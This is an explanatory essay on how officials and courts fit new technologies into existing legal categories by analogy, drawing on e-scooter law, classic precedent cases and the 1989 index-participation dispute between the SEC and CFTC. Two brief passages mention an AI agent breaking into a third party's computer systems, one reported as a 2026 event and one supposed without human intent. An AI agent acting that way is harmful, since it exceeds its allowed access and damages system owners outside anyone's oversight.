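# Fitting new kinds of AI failure into existing legal categories by analogy

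## What does it mean for an AI harm to fit no legal category?

A legal category is a class of things or acts that comes with a set of rules and often a government agency. Examples include "security", "insurance", "product" and "unauthorised access". A firm that issues a security owes its buyers certain disclosures, and a firm that sells insurance must keep money in reserve for claims. When something new appears, the rules that apply to it depend largely on which category officials and judges put it in. They usually decide by asking which known thing it resembles, which lawyers call reasoning by analogy.

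*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. But when an AI system does harm, agencies and courts often have to start from law that is older than the system. They ask whether a chatbot is a product, or whether "unauthorised access" covers a break-in by an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Does relying on older law make agencies miss new kinds of AI harm until the damage is public? The electric scooter, a much simpler machine, illustrates the parts of the problem.

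### Categories, elements and jurisdiction

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new motor vehicles. Congress defined a motor vehicle as one that runs on mechanical power and is built primarily for public roads, excluding anything that runs only on rails. Each of these conditions is an element, meaning something that must be true for the category to apply. A bicycle doesn't qualify because it has no motor, and a golf cart doesn't qualify because it isn't built mainly for the road. *U.S. Micromobility Law (Major Road Work Ahead)* (Martin, 2022) explains that both fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) instead. The wording of one definition therefore sets the boundary between the two agencies' jurisdictions, meaning their legal power over a kind of thing or conduct.

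The elements of a legal category can be very concrete. A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Instruction 3.210 Motor Vehicle* (2017), defines a "motorized scooter" as a device with two wheels in line or three wheels, handlebars, a place to stand or sit, and an electric or gas motor, so a device without handlebars falls outside the definition.

For years NHTSA's lawyers classified small powered vehicles mostly case by case. In their view, a motorised scooter was not a motor vehicle if it could go no faster than 20 miles per hour and looked odd enough that nobody would confuse it with ordinary traffic. If it had a seat, it looked like a moped and so counted as a motor vehicle. In 2005 the agency switched to a speed threshold, which excludes two- and three-wheelers that cannot reach 20 miles per hour. That left slow scooters to the CPSC, which had standards for bicycles (the brakes must stop a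 170-pound rider within fifteen feet, for instance) but still had none for scooters when Martin wrote.

State traffic codes used a far broader definition, under which nearly any self-propelled device that carries a person on a highway is a motor vehicle. So in most states, the same scooter was a motor vehicle under state law but not under federal law. As a motor vehicle, it could not use the sidewalk, and it generally could not use the road because it lacked the equipment states require for registration. When the rental company Bird put a hundred or more scooters on Milwaukee's sidewalks in June 2018, the city sued, partly on these grounds, and Bird withdrew. Wisconsin changed its law the following year.

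A criminal case can also depend on how the law classifies something. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a disabled man whom prosecutors charged with riding his personal electric scooter on a public highway while drunk and holding a beer. He disputed none of that but argued that the scooter was not a "vehicle". The trial court agreed and dismissed the charges, finding that the scooter was an exempt "electric personal assistive mobility device". A higher court reversed, reasoning that he was using it as a vehicle on a public highway.

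*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) distinguishes a gap, where it is unclear whether any existing law applies, from an overlap, where several laws plausibly apply and may conflict. It borrows a classroom example from law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in which somebody invents the houseboat in a world with one set of rules for houses and another for boats. The houseboat fits either description, but calling it an overlap helps people who want to clarify the old rules, while calling it a gap helps people who want new ones.

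Few harms fall entirely outside the law. Crootof and Ard point out that the inventor of a new kind of device must still obey commercial law when selling it, and is still liable for hitting someone with it. Negligence and fraud law likewise apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. A narrower definition is therefore more useful to an agency. An AI harm fits no category when it fails to meet at least one requirement of each category that would give the agency power over it, or when it fits only categories whose rules deal with a different danger.

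### What lawmakers, courts and agencies can do with something new

Officials and judges can extend an existing category, as Britain did with electric scooters. The government's guidance, *Powered transporters*, explains that no special legal regime exists for them, so the law on motor vehicles applies. Extension applies every rule in the category to the new thing, whether or not the rule suits it. London's Metropolitan Police tell riders that they need a licence and insurance, but also that nobody can currently get insurance for a privately owned scooter, which makes riding one in public illegal. Crootof and Ard report that officials and judges overwhelmingly prefer extension to the alternatives. It is familiar and takes little effort, and people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree that it covers the next case. These advantages don't show that the resemblance is a good one,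 and theories of analogy differ over how to judge that.

A new technology can be left outside the existing legal categories. Crootof and Ard call the attitude behind this the permissive approach, a presumption against new rules until somebody identifies harms that are likely and serious enough. This approach leaves the work of getting a rule made to the people the technology hurts, who may be scattered and poorly organised, rather than to the people who profit from it. The effect of fitting no category also depends on the default rule. American scooters that fitted no permitted class of vehicle could not lawfully be used on the street, but manufacturers could sell scooters without meeting a Consumer Product Safety Commission standard because the commission had none for them.

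Lawmakers can also write a new rule. New York's statutory definition of "electric scooter" includes a top speed of 20 miles per hour, according to FindLaw's *VAT § 114-e. Electric scooter*. In August 2026, Illinois enacted age requirements, speed limits and rules on where people may ride, which take effect in January 2027. *Putting on the brakes* (Szalinski, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor said injuries and accidents were rising because there was no clear regulation. A new rule can be deliberately narrow. In 2020 the British government consulted on a definition of "e-scooter" that would apply only to rental trials, according to *E-scooter rental trials outcome and summary of responses*, and all other e-scooters stayed illegal on the road.

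New categories also have elements, which limit what they cover. In the early 2000s the company behind the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled platform, persuaded most states to exempt it from their motor vehicle laws. The exemption required two wheels side by side and a self-balancing mechanism. Martin argues that these requirements were clearly meant to cover that one patented product. But the exemption did not mention a handlebar, so the hoverboard, which has none, turned out to qualify more than a decade later. The stand-up scooter did not qualify, because it has one wheel behind the other.

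Crootof and Ard add a larger way of making new rules, which is to reconsider the whole regime, including who should run it. In 1887, for example, Congress wanted to control railway rates but doubted that courts could do it case by case, so it created a commission with the expertise and staff to watch the industry.

### Four ways to miss a harm

An agency misses a harm when it does not know about it, knows but has no power to act, files it under a category that does not account for the danger, or has the power to act and does not use it. An agency can miss the same harm in several of these ways over time, and if it acts only after newspapers report the harm, it still missed it until then.

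Problems often go unnoticed because records are missing. New cars carry a unique identification number, which helps NHTSA trace models that are repeatedly involved in crashes. Few states have a similar system for scooters, so a dangerous model could injure riders in ten cities before anyone noticed the same model was involved each time.

A harm most plainly fits no legal category when officials have no power to address it. Federal gun law requires a licence from people who make guns for sale or distribution, but not from people who make them for themselves, because few people could do so when Congress passed the law. Crootof and Ard use the example of 3D printers to show that officials may know people are printing guns at home and still have no power to require licences from them.

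Misfiling is harder to spot because the thing misfiled does have a legal category. To spare riders the trouble of registration, lawmakers in many states let scooters onto the road by taking them out of the "motor vehicle" category and treating them much like bicycles. But drunk-driving statutes typically apply to motor vehicles, so in many states the change also put drunk scooter riders beyond those statutes.

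Martin finds that federal agencies had ample authority over the new devices when companies imported or sold them, but little inclination to use it. The CPSC, for example, recalled some products whose batteries caught fire and helped draft voluntary industry standards, but it set no binding standard for a scooter's brakes.

People can disagree about whether an agency lacks a power or is choosing not to use it. NHTSA reads its statute as excluding slow scooters, but Martin thinks the definition is broad enough to include them. A narrow reading is convenient for an agency that has little money for a job or little interest in doing it, so an agency's claim that it lacks a power is worth checking against the statute.

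### Why general-purpose AI strains the categories

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. A scooter has a handful, such as the battery catching fire, the brakes giving out, or the rider falling. Since everyone knows what a scooter is for, an engineer can list most of them before the first sale, and a regulator can write a test for each.

Older AI systems were fairly similar. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats systems that score credit applicants or screen job candidates as typical. Each does one task. The developer trains it on some past cases and tests its predictions on others whose outcomes are known, and an outside auditor can repeat the test. Because most of these systems help someone make decisions about people, they raise much the same concerns about fairness and explanation, which one set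 of rules can address.

General-purpose AI, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents, has no such task. The EU's AI Act defines it partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and write software, so evaluators have no single purpose to test it against. They often can't learn much from its benchmark results about how it will behave once another company has adapted it. Regulators who want a rule for the model itself must rely on features that all its uses share, such as the amount of computing used to train it. These features are easy to measure but, Wang and colleagues argue, often poor guides to harm.

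It can also be unclear which firm is responsible. One firm builds the model, a second adjusts it for some field, and a third puts it into an application. Under American product law, suppliers of parts are liable if the part itself is defective or if they had a substantial role in building it into the finished product. This rule depends on being able to tell the part from the whole, which may be impossible after a second firm has retrained a model. Defendants are also usually liable only for harms they could foresee, and the developer of a system with thousands of particular uses can foresee few of them.

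Several areas of law can therefore cover the same failure mode. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which may result in libel in a search engine or a brief that cites invented cases in a law office. Libel law and the professional rules for lawyers each cover part of this problem, but neither addresses the failure mode itself. Sorting by harm instead does not remove the difficulty. Curl and Rozenshtein group AI harms under six headings (misinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security and psychological harm) and warn that the headings overlap and leave things out. An algorithm that sets prices separately for each customer can fall under privacy, economic harm and bias at once.

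Wang and colleagues conclude that because hiring, lending and law already have their own rules, regulators should mostly govern the uses and consequences of AI, and should write rules for models themselves only where a risk is severe and ordinary rules are impractical. This is persuasive for any harm that arises from a particular use of AI. It is less clear how this approach would help when an AI agent breaks into the systems of a third party who was not using the AI, as happened in 2026.

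### Why finance is a useful test

The AI cases are recent, and counting only the known ones undercounts the misses, because a harm that nobody has noticed appears in no record. Older cases help, and finance has the best supply. For about a century bankers and brokers have invented instruments that did not clearly belong to any category, and officials have had to decide whether each was a security, insurance, a commodity contract or something else. Several federal and state agencies have competed to make that decision or avoided it. Cryptocurrency is a recent example. Crootof and Ard note that different American regulators have classed it as a currency, a security and a commodity, with different obligations in each case. For many of the older instruments, researchers can now find out who lost money, what officials knew at the time, and what power they had.

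The comparison with financial contracts has two weak points. People who design a financial contract often choose its terms to put it in one legal category or keep it out of another, whereas nobody designs an AI failure mode for that purpose. Financial losses also tend to appear eventually in somebody's accounts, while harm to a person after months of conversation with a chatbot may not appear in any data that an agency collects.

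## How does legal reasoning by analogy work, and where does it go wrong?

When lawyers reason by analogy, they compare a new case, called the target case, with a settled one, called the source case. In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), the law professor Cass Sunstein divides this comparison into five steps. A theft on a steamboat, long a favourite example among scholars of legal analogy, shows how the steps work.

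*Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co* (1896) concerned $160 stolen in 1889 from a passenger's stateroom on a steamboat from New York to Albany. The passenger had locked the door and fastened the windows before going to bed. An innkeeper had to repay money stolen from a guest's room even if the inn had taken every care, but a railway company had to pay for a passenger's losses from a sleeping-car berth only if the company had been negligent. The judges had to decide which rule applied to the steamboat company.

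1. The source case has certain features. A guest at an inn pays for a private room and leaves his belongings there while he sleeps, and the room is in a building.
2. The target case shares some of these features. The steamboat passenger also paid for a private room and left his belongings there while he slept, but the room was on a boat.
3. The law treats the source case in a certain way. The innkeeper must repay the guest without proof of negligence.
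4. Some principle explains that treatment. One candidate is that people cannot guard their belongings while they sleep, so whoever sells them the place to sleep should answer for thefts.
5. The same principle covers the target case, so the law should treat it the same way. The steamboat company must repay the passenger.

The New York Court of Appeals reached that result and called the steamer "a floating inn".

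Sunstein considers finding the principle the crucial step and the hardest. The principle suggested above is too broad, since a passenger in a sleeping-car berth cannot guard his belongings while he sleeps either, yet the railway did not owe him the same protection, as a later New York opinion, *Woodrow v. The Travelers Insurance Co*, confirms. A narrower principle would fit both results. Perhaps the innkeeper is liable because he sells a closed room and controls who can get into it, which is also true of a steamboat stateroom but not of a bunk in a shared railway carriage. Someone who only counted shared features might have reached the opposite result for the steamboat, because it has a lot in common with a train. A similarity is relevant when it matters to the reason behind the rule, so nobody can identify one without some idea of that reason.

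Judges often decide a case on a modest reason without settling the larger questions behind it. Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorised agreement, because people who disagree about those questions can still accept it. Larry Alexander, a critic of reasoning by analogy, illustrates the idea in *Bad Beginnings* (1996) with English cases about lost property. In one, someone found a brooch in a house that the authorities had requisitioned. Earlier courts had let a man keep banknotes he found in a shop, but had awarded gold rings found in a pool to the landowner. People with different political philosophies can agree that the brooch is closer to the banknotes, so the finder keeps it. Such agreement lets the court decide the case, but the next official learns little about how far the reason extends.

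### The rule inside an analogy

Scott Brewer argues in *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996) that an analogy has force only if some rule, which he calls the analogy-warranting rule, connects the shared features to the legal result. He calls the justification for that rule the analogy-warranting rationale. In the steamboat case, the rule might be that anyone who sells a closed room for sleeping must compensate the occupant for thefts from it, and the rationale might be that the seller controls who gets in.

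A judge who is unsure which line of cases to follow begins by guessing a rule that would sort the decided cases correctly. Brewer calls this abduction, the inference a scientist makes from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The judge then checks the rule against its rationale, adjusts the rule or the rationale until they fit each other and the decided cases, and applies the rule to the new case.

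The same procedure lets a judge reject an analogy. In *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case, a stranger cared for a man's gravely ill son, and the father later promised to repay him but did not. Courts ordinarily enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return for it, and here the care had come before the promise. Some earlier judges had said a moral obligation was enough, and Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father had one. But he rejected the analogy because the earlier cases all involved a debt that had once been legally enforceable and that another law, such as bankruptcy law, had later cancelled.

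In Brewer's notation, a promise is F if it is morally binding but nothing new was given in return, G if it rests on a cancelled legal debt, and H if it is enforceable. Earlier judges had written, in effect, that every F promise is enforceable. Parker replaced this with the rule that a promise is enforceable if it is both F and G. The father's promise was F but did not rest on a cancelled legal debt, so the stranger lost.

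Both rules fit every case decided before *Mills*, so the cases alone could not show which was right. Somebody had to explain why a cancelled debt should matter. Brewer accepts that judges will disagree about such explanations, but he denies that this leaves them free to decide as they like. The rule must yield the result, and someone must be able to justify how it sorts the cases.

Legal categories also shift as cases accumulate. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), Edward Levi described a cycle in which courts build up a concept, hold it fixed for a time and then break it down. His main example was the liability of manufacturers. On the usual account, a person injured by a defective object could sue its manufacturer only if the two had a contract, unless the object was inherently dangerous, like poison. By 1916, when New York's highest court decided *MacPherson v. Buick*, about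 a car with a defective wooden wheel, the precedents divided products oddly. Makers of coffee urns, hair wash and scaffolds could be liable to people they had no contract with, while makers of circular saws, steam boilers and oil lamps could not.

The court held Buick liable because a carelessly made car, like a mislabelled poison, is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb. That reason covers so many objects that the exception left little of the old rule. *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, argues that manufacturers of mass-market goods had generally owed such a duty all along. If so, the category changed less than Levi thought. But nobody could have told from the objects alone why courts classed a coffee urn as dangerous and a steam boiler as not.

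### Same case or similar case

Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) distinguishes precedent from analogy. A precedent governs a later case that is the same in every relevant respect. A lower court must follow it, even if the judges think it mistaken, or distinguish it by finding a difference that justifies a narrower ruling. An analogy connects cases that are merely similar. It gives a court one reason among others, which may be strong or weak and which the court may reject.

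Whether two cases are the same depends on how broadly the judges describe the facts. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the manufacturer was liable to her although they had no contract. Lamond points out that the ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could injure someone if carelessly made. If the ruling is about articles for human use, it also covers someone hurt by a faulty chair, but if it is about beverages, that person can only argue by analogy.

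The strength of an analogy depends on the question being asked. Lamond observes that knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. It also depends on the rationale for the earlier ruling. Suppose a court has ruled that a woman does not consent to sex with a man who impersonates her husband. If the reason is that physical intimacy in marriage is with one particular person, the ruling extends to a man who impersonates her boyfriend. If the reason is that the impostor drew her into adultery, a different act from the one she agreed to, the ruling does not extend to the boyfriend case, although the two deceptions are almost identical.

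Officials who meet a new technology will seldom have a precedent that settles the matter. They mostly have analogies, which leave them a choice.

### Is it reasoning at all?

If the reason behind the rule decides the outcome, the source case may seem to add nothing. Emily Sherwin makes this point in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) with a Kentucky dispute over part of a cave, between the owner of the land above it and the owner of the entrance. Earlier cases had given mineral deposits to the owner of the surface, and the court gave that owner the disputed part of the cave too. Sherwin argues that no resemblance between caves and minerals, including the fact that both lie underground, could justify this. A rule giving surface owners everything beneath them could, because it is easier to apply and provokes fewer disputes than a rule favouring whoever could best develop the cave. If the court wasn't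 applying some such rule, she argues, it was relying on an intuition, which can't justify the decision.

Alexander reaches the same conclusion and also objects that some past decisions were wrong, so a judge who reasons from them must look for a principle that fits the mistakes too.

Frederick Schauer, another sceptic, argues that following precedent is mostly not analogy either. When an earlier ruling answers the same question that is before the court, the judge follows it because it is binding, and doesn't need to assess how similar the cases are. Katharina Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, notes that Schauer once hoped established social and linguistic categories could determine which similarities count. He gave this up because language has so many categories that almost any two objects share one.

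The main defence comes from Lloyd Weinreb, in *Legal Reason* (2005). He regards legal analogy as a more careful version of how people solve ordinary problems, which is to recall a similar problem and what worked. He argues that if analogies were as unreliable as the critics maintain, lawyers would attack their opponents for using them at all. In practice, they attack the particular analogy and propose a better one. Weinreb also says the argument is hard to settle because legal conclusions have no test comparable to whether a doctor's patient recovers or an engineer's bridge stands. Brian Larson, in *Law's Enterprise*, finds the two sides at an impasse.

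Stevens objects that Weinreb attributes a judge's sense of what matters to experience without explaining why it could not come from the judge's politics, biases or moods. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Flexible Legal Similarity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports two experiments from the *American Journal of Political Science* in which students, some of them law students, read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination case and an earlier case cited as precedent. Participants were more likely to find the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported their own policy views. Students are not judges, and discrimination is an unusually charged subject, but officials have preferences too, such as a poorly funded agency's reluctance to take on new work.

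Officials may do worse without the source cases even if, as the sceptics persuasively argue, every sound analogy needs a principle. Schauer argues that judges who make rules while deciding a single dispute tend to treat its facts as typical. Vivid facts come to mind too easily, serve as a baseline from which the judge adjusts too little, and lead the judge to see the whole problem in their terms. Sherwin agrees but thinks the search for analogies partly corrects this. A judge who reads earlier cases has more situations against which to test a proposed rule, even if the analogies prove nothing. Searching for analogies also keeps new rules narrow, which limits the damage when they are bad.

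She acknowledges that she offers no data for this. Past cases widen a judge's view of harms that people have already suffered and litigated, but they may give little help in imagining new kinds of harm from new technology.

### What experts notice

Schauer and the psychologist Barbara Spellman take a position between the sceptics and the defenders. They accept that an analogy presupposes a principle, but argue that people seldom think of the principle when they draw one. Expert chess players do not recite the principles of chess before they move. Lawyers likewise go straight from one case to another, and their training determines which cases occur to them.

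Lawyers can see similarities between cases that most people would miss. An injury lawyer would connect a defective car with a bottle of ginger beer that had a snail in it, because the buyer could not have discovered the defect in either. A free speech lawyer would connect the American Nazis who wanted to march through Skokie, Illinois, in the 1970s with the civil rights demonstrators of the 1960s, because officials had tried to keep both groups off the streets over their views. The court that upheld the Nazis' right to march cited civil rights cases.

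These examples illustrate the argument, but the evidence for it comes from other people's psychological research. In several experiments, people who had learned the solution to a problem in one field failed to use it on an analogous problem in another. A study of law students found that legal education had no statistically significant effect on verbal reasoning, including reasoning by analogy. Research on architects found that experts focused on abstract relationships while novices focused on the details of an example. Schauer and Spellman conclude that lawyers have no general talent for analogy, but that their extensive knowledge of law helps them see certain similarities. They say more empirical work is needed to find out how often judges actually reason this way.

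The research concerned students and architects, so applying it to regulators requires some extrapolation. If the findings do carry over, an agency's staff will readily notice what a new thing shares with things they already regulate, but may overlook what it shares with things another agency regulates. They are also likely to overlook a danger that only someone with different technical training would recognise.

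### How an analogy can hide a harm

Officials can choose a source case because of features unrelated to the danger. When cars were new, lawyers could ask whether they were more like horse-drawn wagons or trains. *Legal Reasoning*, an introduction on a Harvard website, shows that the answer depends on why trains need strict rules. A car is like a wagon if the reason is that a driver has less control over a train of several carriages, but like a train if the reason is speed and the damage a collision does. Someone who compared only their appearance would choose the wagon, which would be a mistake if the deaths were caused by speed.

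A chatbot resembles a book because both provide words to read. But if the danger comes from months of replies adapted to one person, rules written for books would not address it, because books don't adapt to their readers. Analogy becomes harder when two source cases both look plausible, as happened in the late 1980s with index participations, contracts tied to the value of a basket of shares, which resembled both shares and futures.

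Officials may also apply a category correctly and still miss the harm, when the new case lacks a required element that has no bearing on the danger. An American statute once made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across a state line. It covered cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A man named McBoyle moved a stolen aeroplane between states. Those words describe an aeroplane, but in 1931 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover it. The judges read the general words in light of the list before them, which named only land vehicles. Courts have reason to read criminal statutes narrowly, since people should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden, but here the narrow reading left aeroplane owners without the statute's protection.

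The elements of a legal category usually make sense in the setting lawmakers wrote them for. A requirement of intent separates a burglar from someone who opens the wrong door. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system and no person intended it to, the same requirement may exclude the break-in, though the damage to the system's owner is the same. Proof of loss, an ordinary condition of insurance, similarly kept credit default swaps out of that category. These are contracts in which one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. Officials in such cases have judged the resemblance correctly, so better analogies would not solve the problem. Someone has to change the element or use a different category.

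An analogy starts from something the law has already decided, but sometimes there is no such source case. Decided cases cover some kinds of dispute better than others. Schauer points out that people tend to go to trial when the outcome is uncertain and to settle when it is clear, so the cases that produce written opinions are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Harms that nobody recognised or could trace to a cause produce no opinions. An official who finds no comparable case in the records may rely on a remotely similar one, or may take the absence of cases as a sign that nothing is wrong.

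Reasoning by analogy can extend an old omission to new cases, just as it can an old mistake. If the Consumer Product Safety Commission had treated hoverboards like scooters, for which it had no standard, it would have had no standard for hoverboards either, and the consistency would have seemed to justify the omission.

### Courts must answer, and agencies can decline to look

A court must eventually decide the question before it. Once the steamboat passenger sued, the judges had to say whether he would get his money back. Even a ruling that no existing law covers a claim is a decision, and the losing side can usually appeal. Other lawyers and judges can also find a bad analogy in a published opinion and challenge it.

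Courts, however, can act only when someone brings a case, generally after the harm has happened. Levi, in *Legal Theory*, describes them as "normally timid". Because they decide only the case before them, they struggle to bring about a controversial reform unless they hold to an unpopular position for years.

Administrative agencies can act without waiting for a plaintiff. Weinreb notes that they can also rely on extensive empirical studies when they develop rules, so they depend less than courts on finding a similar case. In principle, this makes them much better placed to notice a harm unlike any before it. But officials may never ask whether a new thing falls within their category. If they don't, they need not publish an opinion, and there may be no decision to appeal. Outsiders may then have no document showing whether officials considered the danger and dismissed it or never thought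 of it.

Levi also mentions that agencies have difficulty withstanding sustained pressure. A company that expects to be regulated has a strong incentive to argue that its product resembles something outside the agency's jurisdiction. The people the product will harm may not yet know that the argument affects them.

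## What happens when a new financial instrument fits two categories?

In 1988 three American stock exchanges wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to class a contract they had designed, called an index participation, as a security. Two futures exchanges in Chicago said it was a futures contract, which would put it under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) instead. Both agencies claimed jurisdiction, and a federal appeals court had to choose between them.

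### How an index participation worked

A share index such as the S&P 500 is a number that tracks the prices of a chosen group of shares. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), which resolved the dispute, the seller of an index participation promised to pay the buyer the value of an index on a future "cash-out day", normally one per quarter. The contract usually had no end date, so the buyer could keep it for another quarter or sell it on the exchange instead of taking the cash. The seller did not have to own any of the shares.

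Suppose a contract is worth $1,000 on the day of the sale. The buyer pays $1,000 and may borrow up to half of it from a broker. A clearing corporation, which stands between the two sides and guarantees payment, credits the $1,000 to the seller. It also requires the seller to keep a security deposit, called the margin, of 150 per cent of the contract's value, or $1,500. If $1,000 worth of the shares in the index would have earned $10 in dividends that quarter, the seller owes the buyer $10. If the index has risen by a tenth when the buyer cashes out, the seller owes another $1,100 and has lost $110 in all. If the index has fallen by half, the seller owes another $500 and has made $490.

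One of the stock exchanges argued that such a high margin made the contract useless as protection against falling prices. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (1990) answered that the seller already has the buyer's $1,000 and needs to add only $500. A pension fund worried about falling share prices could therefore sell index participations, and its gains on them would offset some of its losses on the shares. This practice, called hedging, is one of the main uses of futures contracts.

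### The line between the two agencies

The Seventh Circuit gave rough definitions of both categories. A security is "an undivided interest in a common venture" whose value is uncertain. The standard example is a share, which entitles its holder to part of a company's profits and assets. A futures contract is "a fungible promise" to buy or sell a commodity on a fixed future date. The contracts are fungible, or interchangeable, because they all have the same terms and a clearing house guarantees both sides. If someone agrees to buy 1,000 gallons of orange juice at $1.00 a gallon, without paying for it in advance, and the price reaches $1.50, the seller usually just pays the buyer the $500 difference.

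Securities usually raise money for a business. Futures let people pass on or bet on the risk of a price change without funding a business. Congress had roughly this difference in mind when it created the CFTC in 1974, but options did not fit it. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a set price within a set time. Investors sell options on shares to each other, so the company receives nothing, yet the SEC had always maintained that these options belonged with securities.

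The agencies first went to court over options on mortgages. A Ginnie Mae is a certificate that gives its owner a share of the repayments on a pool of home loans. The Government National Mortgage Association guarantees the payments, but the certificate loses value when interest rates rise. In 1975 the CFTC let the Chicago Board of Trade offer futures on Ginnie Maes, so that mortgage bankers could pass this risk to speculators. By 1981 the exchange was selling about 2.3 million of these contracts a year, each representing $100,000 of mortgages. In February 1981 the SEC let a rival, the Chicago Board Options Exchange, offer options that served much the same purpose, and the Board of Trade sued.

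Cummings (1982), in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC*, ruled for the Board of Trade. A Ginnie Mae was a security, but it had also become a "commodity" in 1975, because Congress had defined that word to cover anything, except onions, in which people traded futures. Congress had also given the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over options "involving" futures. Cummings held that the new options involved the Ginnie Mae futures already on sale, so the SEC had no power to approve the options. The CFTC had banned commodity options in 1978 after persistent abuses and had not lifted the ban for Ginnie Maes, so nobody could trade the new options.

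The agencies had reached their own settlement while the case was pending. *The SEC-CFTC Accord* (Longstreth, 1982) sets out its terms from the viewpoint of an SEC commissioner. The SEC would regulate options on securities and on share indexes. The CFTC would regulate futures on broad share indexes, and options on those futures. The agencies could not agree on how to regulate futures on a single company's shares, so neither could approve them. Congress soon wrote the settlement into law almost word for word.

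However, Congress kept an older rule that gave the CFTC sole authority over anything that was both a security and a futures contract, unless it was also an option on a security. The Seventh Circuit later observed that the settlement had dealt with only a symptom. Many instruments besides options can have features of both categories, and exchanges make money by inventing more of them.

### Two lists of resemblances

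The SEC approved index participations in April 1989, mainly because it considered them "stock". It found that they had four of the five usual features of ordinary shares that the Supreme Court had earlier listed, lacking only voting rights. The CFTC and the futures exchanges started from the seller's promise and compared the contract with futures on share indexes.

| The SEC's list, from the buyer's side | The CFTC's list, from the seller's side |
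| --- | --- |
| The buyer can sell it freely on an exchange | The seller can end it by buying an identical contract, and the clearing corporation cancels the two |
| It pays a sum that matches the dividends on the shares | The seller owes the value of an index on a set day |
| It can gain value | Traders can use it to hedge or to bet on prices |
| The buyer can pledge it for a loan | It has standard terms and a clearing corporation behind it |
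| Missing: votes | Missing: low margin, a fixed end date |

Gramm (1989), who chaired the CFTC, disputed several of the SEC's entries in a letter to two senators. The "dividends" came from another trader rather than a company. A shareholder can transfer shares to anyone by endorsing the certificate, but a buyer could transfer an index participation only through the exchange and pledge it only to a broker. She concluded that the contract had at most two of the five features.

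The judges' more basic objection was that index participations "are not stock in anything". The buyer had no claim on any company, and no pool of shares backed the contract. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, had argued that if index participations were securities, the clearing corporation was in effect running a mutual fund and should register as an investment company. The SEC replied that the clearing corporation need not register because the contract had no issuer, which weakened the SEC's own claim that the contract was stock.

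Index participations could still count as securities in another way. The statutory definition includes a "privilege" on an index of securities and ends with a catch-all, "any instrument commonly known as a 'security'". The judges thought these phrases gave the SEC some basis for its claim. Gramm thought the catch-all did not apply, because the courts' usual test, from the *Howey* case, requires profits to come from other people's efforts, and here they came from market prices.

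Gramm also explained the purposes of the two sets of rules, which help show which similarities were relevant. Securities law mainly makes companies disclose information to investors, and futures law mainly guards markets against manipulation. The buyer of an index participation had no company to investigate but relied on the index not being manipulated. This supports the CFTC's list, but not decisively, because the exchanges planned to sell the contract to small investors through ordinary stockbrokers, whom the SEC already supervised.

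### How the judges chose

The SEC gave two reasons why an index participation was not a futures contract. The first was that it lacked "futurity", since it created a present obligation to pay the current value of the index. The judges disagreed because the buyer could demand the full value only on a cash-out day, which was as far in the future as the settlement date of a comparable futures contract.

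The second reason was that it lacked "bilateralism", because the buyer paid in full at the start and only the seller still had something to do. The judges agreed that it lacked bilateralism but said this was not essential to a futures contract. Another appeals court had treated some gasoline contracts as futures even though the buyers owed nothing more after paying a deposit.

The judges then considered an imaginary contract identical to an index participation except that it tracked wheat prices. By the SEC's reasoning it could not be a futures contract, so the CFTC could not approve it. It was not stock either, and probably not any other kind of security, so the SEC could not approve it. The judges thought it silly that neither agency could approve it. They reasoned that it had to be a futures contract, and they found it hard to see why the version based on share prices was not one too.

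The judges asked the SEC's lawyer whether the CFTC could have approved index participations in 1987, before any stock exchange had applied to trade them. He said yes, but that it could not approve the same contract in 1989 because the SEC had by then claimed it. The judges replied that an instrument's category cannot depend on who asks first.

The American Stock Exchange proposed keeping the contract under the SEC's jurisdiction by calling it an option with an exercise price of zero. The judges replied that by this definition, anyone who pays cash for a car and drives it away has bought an option.

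The judges never found that the contract resembled a future more than a share. "It just doesn't fit", they wrote, and neither agency's label was wrong. They therefore treated it as both, and the rule Congress had left in place decided the case by giving the CFTC priority over such contracts. Sunstein's crucial step, finding the principle behind the source case, would not have settled the matter, because buyers were investing and sellers were hedging. When the SEC asked for a rehearing, the judges refused to prefer either point of view.

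### What happened to the product, and who gained

The court ruled on a Friday, about three months after trading began. The following Monday, the Philadelphia and American exchanges largely limited trading to sales by existing holders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Prompts Limit on Trading of ‘Stock Baskets’*. The president of the American exchange, which had itself lost a product, said the real loser was the American investor.

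The ruling still allowed the CFTC to approve index participations as futures. The agency offered to consider letting stockbrokers register to sell them if futures exchanges listed them. The judges also doubted that the public would lose much. They reasoned that if the contracts were useful, some market in New York, Kansas City or Tokyo would offer them, and Chicago's exchanges would have to follow.

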